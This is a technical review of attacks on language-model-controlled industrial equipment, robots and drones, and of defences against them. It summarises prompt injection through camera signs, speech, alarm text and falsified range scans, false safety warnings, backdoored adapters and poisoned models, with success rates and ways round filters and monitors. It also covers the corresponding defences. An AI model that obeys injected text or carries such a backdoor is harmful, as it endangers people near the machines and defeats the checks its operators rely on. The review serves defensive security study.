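The choice of account also affects whether the server's log identifies the worker who made a request. If one agent serves a whole shift and always logs in as itself, the log records only the agent. The agent could switch the session from one worker to the next, but Diemunsch and colleagues found requests credited to the wrong user in that situation. A separate session for each worker avoids the problem, provided the host application keeps the workers' requests apart.

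Some plants place an aggregating server in front of their machines, which connects to many OPC UA servers and presents them as one. *Secure Data Bridging in Industry 4.0* (2026) uses this arrangement to connect older systems that have no security of their own. An agent can then reach a whole production line through one connection, and the owner can set the agent's permissions in one place. However, an overly broad role on that server gives the agent access to every machine behind it.

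Reading can also be risky, because OPC UA variables may contain text, such as a product name, an operator's note or an alarm message, and an agent that reads one adds the text to its prompt. Anyone who can write to that variable can therefore try to instruct the model. Signing and encryption do not prevent this, because the text is already on the server, which delivers it unaltered. Giving the agent a read-only account limits the damage, but the agent could still give an operator false advice. The risk depends on who else can write to the items the agent reads, and an owner who is setting up an agent may not think to review those permissions.

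Few tests of prompt injection through OPC UA appear to exist, since the survey by Liu and colleagues found few studies of attacks through any middleware. Estimates of how often a model would obey an instruction hidden in an alarm message are therefore mostly guesses from tests in which the text reached the model by a different route.

### The guidance of December 2025

On 3 December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries published joint guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers and networks that run physical processes. The agencies were CISA, the NSA and the FBI from the United States, and counterparts from Australia, Britain, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand (Australian Cyber Security Centre). The guidance is a set of principles for secure integration (NSA, 2025), so it largely leaves the choice of technical measures to each plant.

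According to the guidance, AI can save money and improve decisions, but its risks include process models that drift over time and ways around safety procedures. Drift happens when a model isn't updated to match changes in the plant. As pumps wear and suppliers deliver slightly different material, predictions that were accurate in spring can be wrong by autumn. A language model with outdated notes about a machine can also give wrong answers, which may sound as confident as its earlier ones.

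The risk to safety procedures is more serious when a model can send commands. Factories normally leave safety functions, such as stopping a robot when someone opens the gate to its cell, to simple dedicated equipment that engineers can test thoroughly. A language model is a poor substitute because nobody can test its response to every text it might read. Even without a safety role, an agent told to restart a stopped line might reset an alarm or raise a limit to do so, and a server that lets it write to those items will accept the change. OPC UA permissions can stop the agent from changing safety settings, but somebody has to work out which of a plant's thousands of items affect safety, including those whose names don't indicate this.

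## A ROS 2 robot whose language model reads text, speech and range data

Researchers have tested prompt injection on robots more often than through OPC UA, starting with the easiest route, the operator's own instructions. In *A Study on Prompt Injection Attack Against LLM-Integrated Mobile Robotic Systems*, Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts text and images, drive a small wheeled robot in a simulator. The robot had to find a red can in a room with walls, footballs and another moving robot. At each step the model received a camera picture, a drawing of the distances measured by a laser scanner, and a written instruction. The attacks replaced some of the written instructions. Some replacements were plainly harmful, such as driving into a wall, while others sounded reasonable but told the robot to avoid the object it was looking for.

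GPT-4o flagged between 19% and 33% of the harmful instructions and none of the reasonable-sounding ones. After the team added a warning to the prompt that instructions might come from an attacker, the model flagged 21% to 40% of the harmful instructions and 13% to 54% of the reasonable-sounding ones, depending on how many of the instructions were attacks. The paper's headline figure, an "overall improvement" of 30.8%, averages relative changes in detection, mission score, computation and response time, so it does not mean that 30.8% fewer attacks succeeded. The figure is also hard to interpret because the formula divides by the detection score without the warning, which was zero for one kind of attack.

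### From a sign to the wheels

*RIPA* (Dorzhiev, June 2026) attacked the robot through its sensors instead of through the operator's instructions. The study used a TurtleBot3 simulated in Gazebo, running ROS 2 with DDS security off, which is the default. The robot's three inputs all became text in a prompt.

A text-recognition program reads any writing in the camera picture and publishes it on a topic for object labels. A speech recogniser, Whisper, publishes its transcripts on the same topic. The controller node passes this text to the language model, which outputs a label for an action, such as driving to zone A or zone B. Ordinary code turns the label into a speed and publishes that speed on the velocity topic.

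Range data reach the model by a different path. The laser scanner measures 360 distances around the robot. A node sorts them into eight sectors, keeps the shortest distance in each, and writes a short description of which directions are clear. A controller node then inserts the description into the system prompt, which is normally reserved for the developer's standing instructions. The model chooses to drive forward, turn left or stop.

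In the camera and microphone tests, the robot's real task arrived through the same label topic as the attack. A harmless label told the robot to go to zone A, and an attack label contained the same order plus a conflicting one for zone B. The model had no separate operator instruction to compare with the label. A warehouse robot that gets its job from a tablet and reads labels only to find the right box could compare the two. RIPA tests a robot designed to take commands from its surroundings, which probably raises the attack success rates.

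### Five models, 100 runs each

Dorzhiev tested three attack wordings on five models, with 100 runs for each combination. An attack succeeded if the robot headed for zone B. With the harmless label, every model chose zone A every time.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Openly overrides the task | Imitates a system message | Imitates prompt formatting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3n-E4B | about 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
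| Qwen 2.5-7B | 7 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | 8 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 | 99% | 93% | 61% |

Llama-3.3-70B followed every attack, while the much smaller Llama-3-8B and Qwen 2.5-7B never followed the open override, so a larger model is not automatically safer. But the study cannot isolate the effect of size, because it includes only one model of each size, and the models also differ in family, training and, in DeepSeek's case, hosting company. Even the two Llamas come from different releases. DeepSeek's size is also ambiguous, since only about 13 billion of its parameters are active at a time. Isolating the effect of size would require testing several sizes from one family, trained in the same way. Dorzhiev acknowledges most of this in the results, although the abstract describes robustness as "model-specific rather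 than scale-dependent".

The 100 runs also provide less evidence than their number suggests. Dorzhiev set the models to choose the most likely next word each time, so most runs repeated the same answer to the same text. A score of 0 out of 100 shows that one particular sentence failed, but another sentence with the same aim might have worked. Repetition did help with DeepSeek, whose answers varied because of how its host runs it. After five runs, the third wording seemed to succeed every time, but the rate over 100 runs was 61%. That rate counts 15 runs that timed out as failures. Among the 85 runs with an answer, the attack succeeded in 72%.

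The study included little testing of the camera and microphone themselves. For the camera, Dorzhiev generated five images of text on a computer, one of them blurred, and the recognition program preserved the attack wording in all five. A real robot would see a label at an angle, in poor light and while moving. For speech, a program read each attack aloud once, Whisper transcribed it once, and DeepSeek received that transcript 30 times. Two of the three attacks succeeded in all 30 runs, and the third succeeded in 29 and timed out once.

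The third spoken attack is the most informative because it worked more often than the intact written version, even though transcription destroyed almost all of its imitation formatting. This suggests that the model was responding to the meaning of the words. Stripping suspicious formatting from the inputs would not have stopped the attack. Dorzhiev also proposes a filter for text and speech, which stopped the known attack patterns but not all reworded ones.

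### False readings of the surroundings

The filter does not inspect the range data, which enter the prompt by the other path. In this test, a hostile node published false scans on the range topic ten times a second. The robot's software turned these scans into a description and passed it to the model, so the attacker did not have to write any text.

Dorzhiev tried three false scenes on DeepSeek, 30 times each, and all 90 runs succeeded. An obstacle straight ahead made the robot turn left, and obstacles on all sides made it stop. The robot also stopped in the third scene, where the way ahead was clear but the other seven sectors were blocked.

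Dorzhiev says this result is to be expected because the controller accepts the description without checking it. In the first two scenes, the model responded as a sensible driver would to that information, and a conventional navigation program would probably have done much the same. The third result is more specific to this model and prompt, because the robot gave up a path that its own description listed as open. None of the scenes involved hiding a real obstacle from the model, which would have been more dangerous.

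The simulated scanner was not running during these tests, so the topic carried only the false scans. On a working robot, the real scanner would keep publishing to the same topic, and the description might alternate between the real and false scans. To prevent this, an attacker would have to silence the scanner or publish faster than it does.

The survey by Liu and colleagues distinguishes this attack on facts from an attack on instructions, because the model can follow the operator's request and still act wrongly. A filter that looks for commands will miss a statement that the left side is blocked, since it contains no command. Only 4 of the survey's 58 attack records deal directly with this kind of corrupted world state.

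*Breaking Planner Integrity Boundary* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), one of the few other studies, left the user's request unchanged and falsified what the planner was told about objects, places and completed steps. Across three simulated platforms, the attacks changed the plan clearly more often than they changed the final outcome. For example, a planner may accept that a cup is in another room, but the robot can carry out the plan only if it finds one there. RIPA could not reveal this gap because its robot had only a few simple actions and could always carry them out.

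### Why not command the motors directly?

On an unsecured ROS 2 network, a node that can publish false scans can also drive the robot directly by publishing to the velocity topic. Dorzhiev acknowledges this but argues that false scans are harder to notice. Some robots have a monitor that blocks velocity commands the model did not choose, but a command the model chooses in response to a false scan passes. The logs then show the robot avoiding an obstacle, so the movement looks justified. Sending motor commands directly also would not have tested whether the model checks the information it receives about its surroundings.

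The reply makes sense for an attacker who wants to delay a robot for weeks without anyone suspecting sabotage. It is less convincing for one who wants a crash, since publishing to the velocity topic is more direct. The attack matters most on a robot with DDS security switched on, a case the study didn't test. An intruder who has taken over the range sensor's program on such a robot can publish only range readings, so sending the model false readings may be the only way left to move the robot.

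DDS security, which checks a program's certificate and its permissions for each topic, would close some of these routes and leave others open:

| How the false content gets in | Does DDS security stop it? |
|---|---|
| A stranger's node publishes range readings | Yes, because it has no valid certificate |
| A node with another job publishes range readings | Yes, if its permissions leave out that topic |
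| An intruder controls the range sensor's own program | No, because that program may publish readings |
| Someone puts a sign in front of the camera | No, because the robot's own program publishes the words |
| Someone speaks near the microphone | No, for the same reason |

Content arriving through the routes that stay open has to be checked. The 2024 robot had a simple check in ordinary code, which compared each planned move with the scanner's distances and rejected moves that came too close to an obstacle. This stops the robot from hitting a wall if malicious instructions cause the model to plan such a move. It would not help against false scans, because the check uses the same scans as the model. A second sensor would help, as would comparing successive scans. If an open room appears to close in on every side between one scan and the next, the cause is more likely to be a fault or an attack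 than a real change in the room.

### False safety warnings

An attacker can also disrupt a robot by making it too careful. Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots*, tested the effect of playing plausible safety warnings near a robot that listens for speech. The warnings were a few words long. They were either orders to stop or reports of a hazard, such as smoke, and none was a request for the model to break a rule.

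The tests covered only the models' decisions. Each model received a computer-generated picture of a home, a household task, the conversation so far and a transcript of what the microphone had supposedly picked up. It chose one of 25 actions, such as picking something up, calling a person or stopping. Steinberg and Gal compared four models under seven versions of the system prompt, one that trusted speech and six with a defence.

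The next table covers the five most effective of the 15 warnings. "Any disruption" includes stops, false alarms to a person, and replies in which the robot acknowledged the warning and did not proceed with its task.

| Model | Stops, speech trusted | Stops, told to distrust speech | Any disruption, told to distrust speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 71% | 5% | 5% |
| GPT-5-Nano | 70% | 2% | 27% |
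| InternVL3.5-38B | 45% | 30% | 34% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 84% | 10% | 98% |

The undefended models stopped much less often across all 15 warnings, in roughly 10% to 40% of cases. Qwen's 98% overstates the effect of the attack, because that model often stalled even without a warning. The paper's net figure for the increase caused by the warnings is 31.5 percentage points.

When told to distrust speech, all four models responded to fewer than 7% of genuine hazards, although the instruction looks like a good defence against false warnings for Gemini. The central problem is that a false warning and a true one can use exactly the same words, so the model cannot distinguish them using the transcript.

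The other defences had similar trouble. Prompting the models to obey only registered voices lowered the average stop rate only from 68% to 58%. A model cannot recognise a voice from a transcript, so that check has to happen before the speech becomes text. Prompting the models to compare warnings with the camera image helped three of them, but raised InternVL's stop rate from 45% with no defence to 71%. Requiring several signals within five seconds brought the average down to 9%, the lowest of all, though Qwen was still disrupted in 87% of cases.

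Every model stopped more often after two different warnings than after one, while repeating the same warning had no consistent effect. The models' explanations often treated the second warning as independent confirmation of the first. Safety engineers reason the same way when a smoke detector and a heat sensor both go off, but they know the two devices are separate, whereas a transcript does not show that both warnings came from the same loudspeaker.

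Safety training does not seem to be the cause, at least in Qwen. A version of the model with that training removed stopped at almost the same rate, 14.5% against 13.8%, and was far worse at its normal work.

Attacks also succeeded less often when the operator's instructions came through a separate text channel and only background speech went into the transcript. The success rate was 2% to 4%, compared with 5% to 14% when the operator also spoke. These figures pool all warnings and prompts. Steinberg and Gal also recommend voice checks before transcription and physical safety devices outside the model, but they did not test either.

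Steinberg and Gal admit that someone close enough to play a sound could usually unplug the robot or stand in its way, and factories deliberately let anyone press the emergency stop. A needless stop is a nuisance in a warehouse aisle but more serious when the robot is bringing someone medicine. An intruder who took over a cloud speech service used by a whole fleet could attack all of its robots without being near them.

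### From simulation to real robots

The attack route RIPA describes should also work on a physical robot, since the programs between the sensor and the velocity topic could be the same. The percentages it reports will probably differ, because they depend on the model, the prompt and how well a real camera or microphone picks up the attack.

The nearest test with a physical vehicle supports the first point. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) placed a second vehicle in front of a small robotic car, so the right decision was to stop. They then put a printed sign on or beside the obstacle and photographed the scene with the car's camera in different light and positions. GPT-4o wrongly chose to proceed in 4% of cases without a sign and in 88% or 93% with one, depending on where the sign was. For InternVL, an open model, the rate rose from 17% to 54% or 42%. In one example, GPT-4o's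 explanation mentioned the risk of a collision and then cited the sign as a reason to drive on.

Burbano and colleagues used a search program to choose the signs' wording and appearance, so their rates apply to a determined attacker. Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, instead wrote 20 plain notes by hand and put them on a table where a robot arm was supposed to sort plastic fruit and vegetables. In 1,800 attack trials per model, the notes changed the plan as intended in 27% of cases for GPT-4o, 29% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5% for Qwen3-VL-32B, while harmless notes never did. The models worked from photographs of the real table, and the arm did not carry out the plans.

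Notes that only looked like labels never worked, while notes presented as coming from an operator or a safety system succeeded in 57% to 80% of trials with GPT-4o and Gemini. In nearly every successful trial, the model's explanation mentioned the note. Unlike RIPA's robot, these models received the operator's command separately from the text in the camera image. They often followed the note anyway, so this separation is not enough by itself.

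Three defences worked well on these notes. A prompt telling the models to ignore text in the scene cut successful attacks by 75% to 100%, and a second query to check the plan cut them by 85% to 100%. Covering all text in the picture stopped every attack, but a warehouse robot with that defence could no longer read the label on the box it was sent to fetch. Burbano and colleagues describe the same problem for vehicles, which sometimes must obey a stranger's sign at roadworks. They conclude that a robot has to judge whether an instruction is appropriate in its situation, which is much harder than finding text.

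For a direct comparison of simulation and reality, the best evidence comes from the group behind the 2024 study. Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability in LLM-Integrated Robotic Systems*, repeated part of their test on a physical Pioneer robot with foam blocks as obstacles. They used a mission score that gives 1 for a completed mission and partial credit otherwise:

| Attack on the instructions | Simulated, no defence | Simulated, defended | Physical, no defence | Physical, defended |
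|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly harmful | 0.22 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Sounds reasonable | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.32 |

The defence helped in both settings, but the simulator exaggerated both the damage from the attacks and the benefit of the defence. The comparison covered one model on one fixed layout. The attacks came through the operator's instructions, so it did not test how well a camera or microphone would transmit an attack.

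The only evidence so far on what happens when robots share information also comes from simulation. Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026) found in *When Prompts Control Robots* that an attack on one robot's model could spread to other robots through the parts of the prompt they shared. If this also happens in real fleets, one misleading sign could affect robots that never pass it.

Most of the models in these studies are small or no longer current. There seems to be no published test of how a physical robot run by one of today's leading models responds to a misleading sign, voice or range reading. *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested nine leading models in direct control of physical robot arms. The models could handle a variety of tasks but were not yet precise or efficient enough to finish within a practical number of actions.

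The closest evidence on their safety comes from tests of dangerous requests by the operator. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) gave seven leading models five such requests, including one to put a can of compressed air on a burner. In text, the models refused 73% of the time. When the same models controlled a simulated two-armed robot by moving its grippers, they refused 19% of the time. Six of them then controlled the physical robot in the same way and refused in 18% of 612 trials. When three models set the joint angles instead, the physical and simulated results differed more, with refusal rates of 41% on the physical robot and 31% in simulation. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every request in text but none on the physical robot.

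These results suggest that simulation is a reasonable guide to how a model decides, at least when it closely copies the real scene. They do not show whether the same models would obey a stranger's sign. Newer models may well be better at resisting one, since developers train them to rank an operator's instructions above text they come across. But a model's refusals look like a poor second line of defence once an attack has got through. Sun and colleagues found that only 12 of 214 safety refusals on the physical robot came in the middle of a task. The models therefore seem to check for danger mainly at the start, but a sign or a voice usually reaches a robot when it is already working.

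## A ROS 2 robot whose language model was tampered with in training

An attacker who can change a robot's language model before the owner installs it doesn't need a misleading sign, voice or sensor reading. The usual method is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present, such as a particular phrase in a request. The model otherwise works normally, so the owner has little reason to suspect it. In *From Prompt to Physical Action*, Xie and Wei-Kocsis (2026) tested whether a backdoor in the model could affect a robot's wheels through ROS 2.

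### Adapters from strangers

Few robot makers can afford to train a large language model from scratch, so they fine-tune an existing one, which means training it further on examples of the job. A cheap form of fine-tuning called LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small add-on, the adapter. Most of a model consists of matrices, large grids of numbers that turn one list of numbers into another. Obidov, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LoRAScan*, write a layer with an adapter as

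y = W₀h + (α/r)BAh

Here h is the layer's input, y is its output, and W₀ is the original matrix. Training changes only A and B, two thin matrices whose shorter side has length r, and α controls how strongly they affect y. If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With r = 16, A and B together contain about 131,000, less than 1% as many.

Adapters are small enough to share easily. Lelle (2026) reports in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* that public hubs such as Hugging Face host hundreds of thousands of them, and that users often deploy them after only a quick check. An adapter adds its own term to the output of many layers, so it can change almost anything the model does. Whoever trains it can include examples that link a trigger to a harmful output, and the adapter learns this link along with its advertised task. The downloaded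 file is almost entirely numbers, and nobody can tell from reading them what the adapter will do.

One of Lelle's backdoored adapters was for a model that screens text for prompt injection. It classified 95.7% of normal test texts correctly, the same as a clean adapter, but let through every injection that contained the trigger. A robot maker who installed it as a defence would have given the adapter's publisher a way past the filter.

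### From a request to the wheels

Xie and Wei-Kocsis assumed that an attacker publishes a backdoored adapter and a company loads it into a model on its own computer. The attacker has no access to the robot, the network or the prompts, and ROS 2 works as designed.

The system has three ROS 2 nodes. The interaction node takes the user's request as text, so a spoken request would first have to go through a speech recogniser. The LLM node sends the request to the language model, which returns a JSON command with a forward speed, a turning speed and a duration. Ordinary code checks the command's structure and extracts the values. The control node then puts the values into a ROS 2 velocity message and publishes it on the velocity topic to drive the motors.

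The researchers built two kinds of backdoor. The first altered the model's reasoning. The trigger changed a short plain-language instruction that the model wrote first, and the ROS 2 node then prompted the model again for the JSON command. The second altered the structured output, so the trigger led directly to the wrong JSON. An attack counted as successful only if the robot made the attacker's chosen turn after the user had asked for something else.

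| | Altered reasoning | Altered structured output | Altered structured output, with a second model checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success | Not reliable; no rate given | About 83% | About 20% |
| Normal requests carried out correctly | Not given | Over 93% | About the same |
| Delay from request to movement | Not given | Under 1 second | 8–9 seconds |

The success rates are averages over four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The delay figures exclude one of these, a DeepSeek model, because its response times varied too much after fine-tuning.

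With altered reasoning, the trigger changed the plain-language instruction, but the JSON that followed generally matched the original request. Xie and Wei-Kocsis conclude that a backdoor has to match the command format to reach the robot. That is true of their pipeline, where the model could still follow the user's request when it answered the second prompt, but probably not of a robot like Dorzhiev's, whose model outputs an action label that ordinary code converts into a speed. A backdoor that changed that label would also change the movement, so a plain-language step is not a dependable safeguard.

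Some robots don't use JSON and instead use models that turn images and instructions directly into movements. In *TrapVLA*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in such models. The trigger could, for example, make a robot grasp slightly to one side of an object. The attack worked in simulation and on real robots, and performance on normal tasks stayed largely the same.

The attack is a little less stealthy than Xie and Wei-Kocsis claim. The untampered system carried out nearly 100% of normal requests correctly, compared with 93% for the backdoored one, which would therefore fail on about one ordinary request in 14. An attentive owner might notice that on a robot with four basic movements. The paper doesn't separate the effect of the backdoor from that of fine-tuning in general, so a more careful attacker might avoid the drop.

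### A valid command that nobody requested

Suppose the user asks the robot to drive forward and the trigger makes the model return a turn. The parser checks that the JSON is complete and has a number in each expected field. The command passes because turning is one of the things the robot is supposed to do, and the same JSON would be correct if the user had asked for a turn. The parser never receives the request, so stricter format rules would not help it detect the mismatch. Most of the other checks on a robot have the same limitation:

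| Check | What it examines | Result for the wrong turn |
|---|---|---|
| Parser | Structure of the JSON | Passes |
| Speed limit | Size of the numbers | Passes, because the speed is normal |
| DDS security | Which program sent the message | Passes, because the usual program sent it |
| Obstacle check | Space around the robot | Passes unless something is in the way |
| Check of meaning | Whether the command fits the request | Should fail |

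Tanveer (2026) likewise argues in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* that a correctly formatted tool call from a software agent does not establish that the user authorised it. Format checks are still useful because they catch garbled output and restrict a backdoor to commands the interface can express. An attacker can do much less with a robot that accepts only four slow movements than with one that accepts any speed.

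### Three quarters of attacks blocked, eight seconds later

Xie and Wei-Kocsis added a check between the language model and the control node. A separate model, Llama-3-8B, judged whether the JSON command matched the user's request. If it didn't, the system blocked the command and issued a warning. This stopped roughly three quarters of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

A delay of 8 or 9 seconds is tolerable for a robot that gets a new job every few minutes, but not for one that somebody steers by voice. A warehouse robot moving at 2 metres per second would travel another 16 to 18 metres while it waited for approval of the word "stop". A sensible design would send stop commands by a route that doesn't involve a language model. Smaller checking models could shorten the delay, but in early trials those with about 3 billion parameters produced unstable JSON and inconsistent judgements.

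Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, built a faster check for agents that run commands on a computer. A small classifier screens every command in about 4 milliseconds. A language model then reviews only the commands that look dangerous, using the conversation to decide whether the user's request justifies them. The average delay was 520 milliseconds. The system caught every instance of the one harmful command in the test, an upload of the user's credentials, and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate commands.

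A robot would benefit less from the classifier. Uploading credentials looks suspicious whatever the user asked for, but turning left does not, so nearly every movement command would need the slower comparison. In the *SilentCall* test, the classifier sent about 43% of commands on to the comparison, so each comparison took roughly 1.2 seconds. That is still far faster than 8 or 9 seconds, although the two teams used different models and tasks.

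### An honest operator and a harmless request

A filter can look for the instructions that prompt injection places in a model's input, but a backdoor is in the model itself, and an ordinary request from an authorized operator can trigger it. Xie and Wei-Kocsis used an everyday phrase as their trigger, one that an operator might well use unknowingly. Nobody would set an input filter to remove the phrase without already knowing what it does. Prompting the model to distrust outside text doesn't help either, because this text comes from the operator.

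Pallakonda and colleagues' backdoor responded to routine background information that the software supplies to the model, so the trigger doesn't have to be in the request. When the trigger was present, the backdoor worked on at least 99.6% of requests, and in the main tests the models' replies never mentioned the extra command.

*Silent Sabotage* (Obidov, Akki and colleagues, 2026) used a series of the robot's own past movements as the trigger. The simulated robot dogs then stopped in every trial but one, in which the robot had left the room before the attack began. The researchers inserted the movements into the robot's record by hand, so the test does not show how often the series would occur naturally.

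An attacker has to choose between a common trigger phrase and a rare one. A common phrase requires no access to the robot, but it sets off the backdoor often, so the owner is likely to notice. A rare phrase keeps the backdoor hidden for longer, but somebody has to get it into the prompt at the right moment, perhaps by putting a sign in front of the camera. Covering all text in the camera image would keep the model from reading the sign. Prompting a backdoored model to ignore signs might not work, since the backdoor could override the prompt.

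### One small car and one wrong turn

Evidence that backdoors of this kind work on physical robots is still thin. Xie and Wei-Kocsis used one small robot car and Turtlesim, a teaching simulator in which a turtle moves around a flat window. The only harmful action was an unwanted turn, and 83% of requests with the trigger led to one. The paper doesn't report the number of trials or separate success rates for the car and the simulator, so it is hard to judge how precise that figure is. The system also sent commands straight to the motors, without a navigation program that might stop the robot from driving into a wall. With such a program, fewer of the unwanted turns would probably end in an accident.

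The result may also not hold for larger models. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran several published attacks under the same conditions and found that their success depended heavily on the model and did not rise steadily with model size.

### Signatures and scanners

A company that downloads an adapter can check where it came from. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) describes three kinds of claim that a publisher can sign: that the file is unaltered, that the publisher made it from certain inputs by a certain process, and that it has some property, such as a test score. The signature proves who made the claim, but the company still has to decide whether to believe the publisher. NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to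 AI Models*.

A signature would not have revealed the backdoor in Xie and Wei-Kocsis's scenario, because the attacker published the adapter and could have signed it. A signature would stop somebody else from replacing a good adapter with a bad one on a hub or on the company's server, if the company checks the signature again just before loading the model, as the Coalition advises. Signatures also let a company accept adapters only from publishers it knows and, after an incident, find every robot that uses a bad one. But as Lelle points out, users can verify a public base model by its hash, a short fingerprint of the file, but have no independent way to verify an adapter's training data.

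Scanners look for the backdoor, and some have done very well in tests. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, correctly classified all 100 test adapters for each of three small models without running them. They assumed that the attacker had not adapted to the detector, which is a big assumption once the method is public. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, recovered part of the trigger from all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, but found that an attacker who knows the selection rule can defeat the method. Detectors can also fail on an unfamiliar model. Lelle's weight-based detector was perfect on one model but scored 0.65 on a larger one, where 0.5 is chance, although a test of the adapters' behaviour still worked on the larger model.

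Another approach is to monitor the adapter while it runs. LoRAScan, a detector built by Obidov, Guo and colleagues, measures the adapter's internal response to each input and rejects inputs that produce unusual spikes. It rejected 98.5% of inputs with a trigger and accepted 96.6% of normal ones, adding about 30 milliseconds per input. A robot could accommodate that delay much more easily than the delay from a second language model. However, the 75 adapters in the test were for chat models, and a robot that rejects one normal request in 29 would annoy its users. LoRAScan also needs the adapter to be kept separate from the base model. Tanveer notes that a separate adapter is easier to inspect and remove than changes made directly to the base model, which is a good reason not to merge the two.

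Companies can avoid the risk from strangers' adapters by training their own, which may not take much data for a robot with a limited set of commands, but they would still depend on whoever made the base model. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that backdoors planted in a model's original training data can survive later harmless training to act as an agent. Scanning a whole model is harder than scanning an adapter. Tanveer's scanner identified four of five backdoored models, but it marked the fifth and all 17 clean ones as "suspicious", so it cleared none of them. A Microsoft scanner did better, detecting 36 of 41 backdoored models with no false alarms among 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), though it may miss triggers that depend on context.

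None of these scanners would have found the backdoor in the robot dogs. Obidov, Akki and colleagues put it in the hidden instructions of a robot controller offered as an online service and did not change the model's parameters. Customers of such a service receive no model to scan and no file whose signature they could check, so they can inspect only the commands it returns.

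## DroneServer: a drone interface that treats the model as untrusted

DroneServer checks each command a model sends to a drone before the drone acts on it. An owner needs such a check when the model's commands are all they can inspect. DroneServer is an MCP server that runs on a Linux machine in the cloud, offers flight functions as tools to any MCP application, and translates tool calls into MAVLink. Its developers, at the University of California, Irvine, call the model an "untrusted commander". The model may be making a mistake or following an attacker's instructions, and the server cannot distinguish the two cases.

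DroneServer's developers did not treat the model as untrusted at first. *A Universal Large Language Model* (Ramos Silva and Burke, 2026) presented a first version with 45 tools and left open how to test its safety. Failures had already occurred without an attacker, because models acted as if the drone had arrived as soon as they sent the command. When the operator asked for a takeoff and a flight to a location, the model sent the second command before the climb was finished, and the simulated drone hit an obstacle. The later version, which the team flew in August 2026, has 98 tools and a series of checks that every call must pass.

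Most of the tools are high-level commands such as "take off to 20 metres" or "fly to this position", so the model does not set the throttle. But they cover nearly everything in MavSDK, a common programming library for drones, including cutting the motors and opening the autopilot's command shell. Models chose only 58 of the 98 tools in the scored tests. An owner could probably remove many of the other 40, leaving a misled model fewer tools to misuse. A shorter list would also suit small models better, since the full one adds about 23,300 tokens to every conversation. One model running on a laptop ran out of time in all three trials without completing a turn.

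### The private network and an exposed simulator

The team used the VPN service Tailscale to put the server, the links to the drones and the application that contains the model inside a private network. The only traffic that crosses the network's boundary is the application's outgoing requests to the model's provider. The team scanned the system from outside and found no reachable ports.

An earlier check from outside had revealed two problems. The team used Docker, which runs programs in separate containers, and the ports Docker opens bypass the machine's ordinary firewall. A machine can therefore look closed to its owner while it accepts connections from anywhere. The team's PX4 simulator had also been listening on every network address the machine had, so anyone on the internet could have sent it commands.

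A crash in a simulator can't injure anyone, but this one runs the autopilot software that flies real aircraft, and the people who left it exposed were building a security system at the time. The Brown researchers had found their own Baxter robot online in much the same way. In both cases the owners learned about the exposure only by checking from outside their networks, an easy test that any owner can repeat after changing the network.

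The paper's main text does not mention MAVLink signing and describes the vehicle links only as part of the private network. PX4's guide allows this, but DroneServer checks only the commands that go through it. In the first flights, a laptop with ordinary ground station software had its own connection to the drone, and a small onboard computer passed MAVLink traffic straight to the flight controller. An intruder on such a laptop could bypass all of the server's checks and command the drone. Ramos Silva and Burke acknowledge that a compromised device inside the network defeats this protection.

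A misled model might use the same gap to reach the drone directly if the application also gives it a command shell on a machine inside the network.

### One takeoff, from the model to the motors

In one of the team's standard tasks, the drone must climb to 20 metres, hold for about ten seconds and land. The model arms the motors, then calls the takeoff tool with an altitude of 20 metres.

The server first authenticates the MCP client, then checks the aircraft's state. If telemetry is missing or out of date, the server cannot determine that state, so it refuses takeoff and any other command that adds energy or begins a new movement. It still accepts commands that bring the aircraft to rest or recover it, such as landing, holding position or returning to the launch point.

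Next the server determines how serious the command is:

| Level | Examples | Needs confirmation? |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Reading the position | No |
| Normal | Taking off, flying to a point | No |
| Critical in some circumstances | Disarming in the air, clearing a geofence in flight, changing a safety setting | When those circumstances apply |
| Always critical | Cutting the motors, using the autopilot's shell | Yes |

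The third level exists because the same command can be routine or disastrous. Disarming a drone on the ground is how every flight ends, but disarming it at 20 metres makes it fall to the ground in about two seconds.

A takeoff is a normal command, so it needs no confirmation. The server checks that the client has permission for such commands and is not sending them too fast. It then compares the altitude with the fixed ceiling and the location with the geofence. Finally, it checks preconditions, meaning whether the command makes sense in the aircraft's current state.

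If a command fails a check, the server returns the name of the rule and a suggested fix. If the checking code itself fails, the server blocks the command. The developers attached the checks to the step that registers a tool, so nobody can add a tool that skips them. An automated test also fails if a normal or critical tool has neither a rule nor a written reason for not having one.

Once the takeoff request passes the server's checks, the server sends the command over MAVLink. The autopilot starts the climb and keeps the aircraft stable, which requires corrections far faster than a language model can produce. The takeoff call returns when the climb is complete, so the model can no longer mistake the start of the climb for its end and send the drone off too early.

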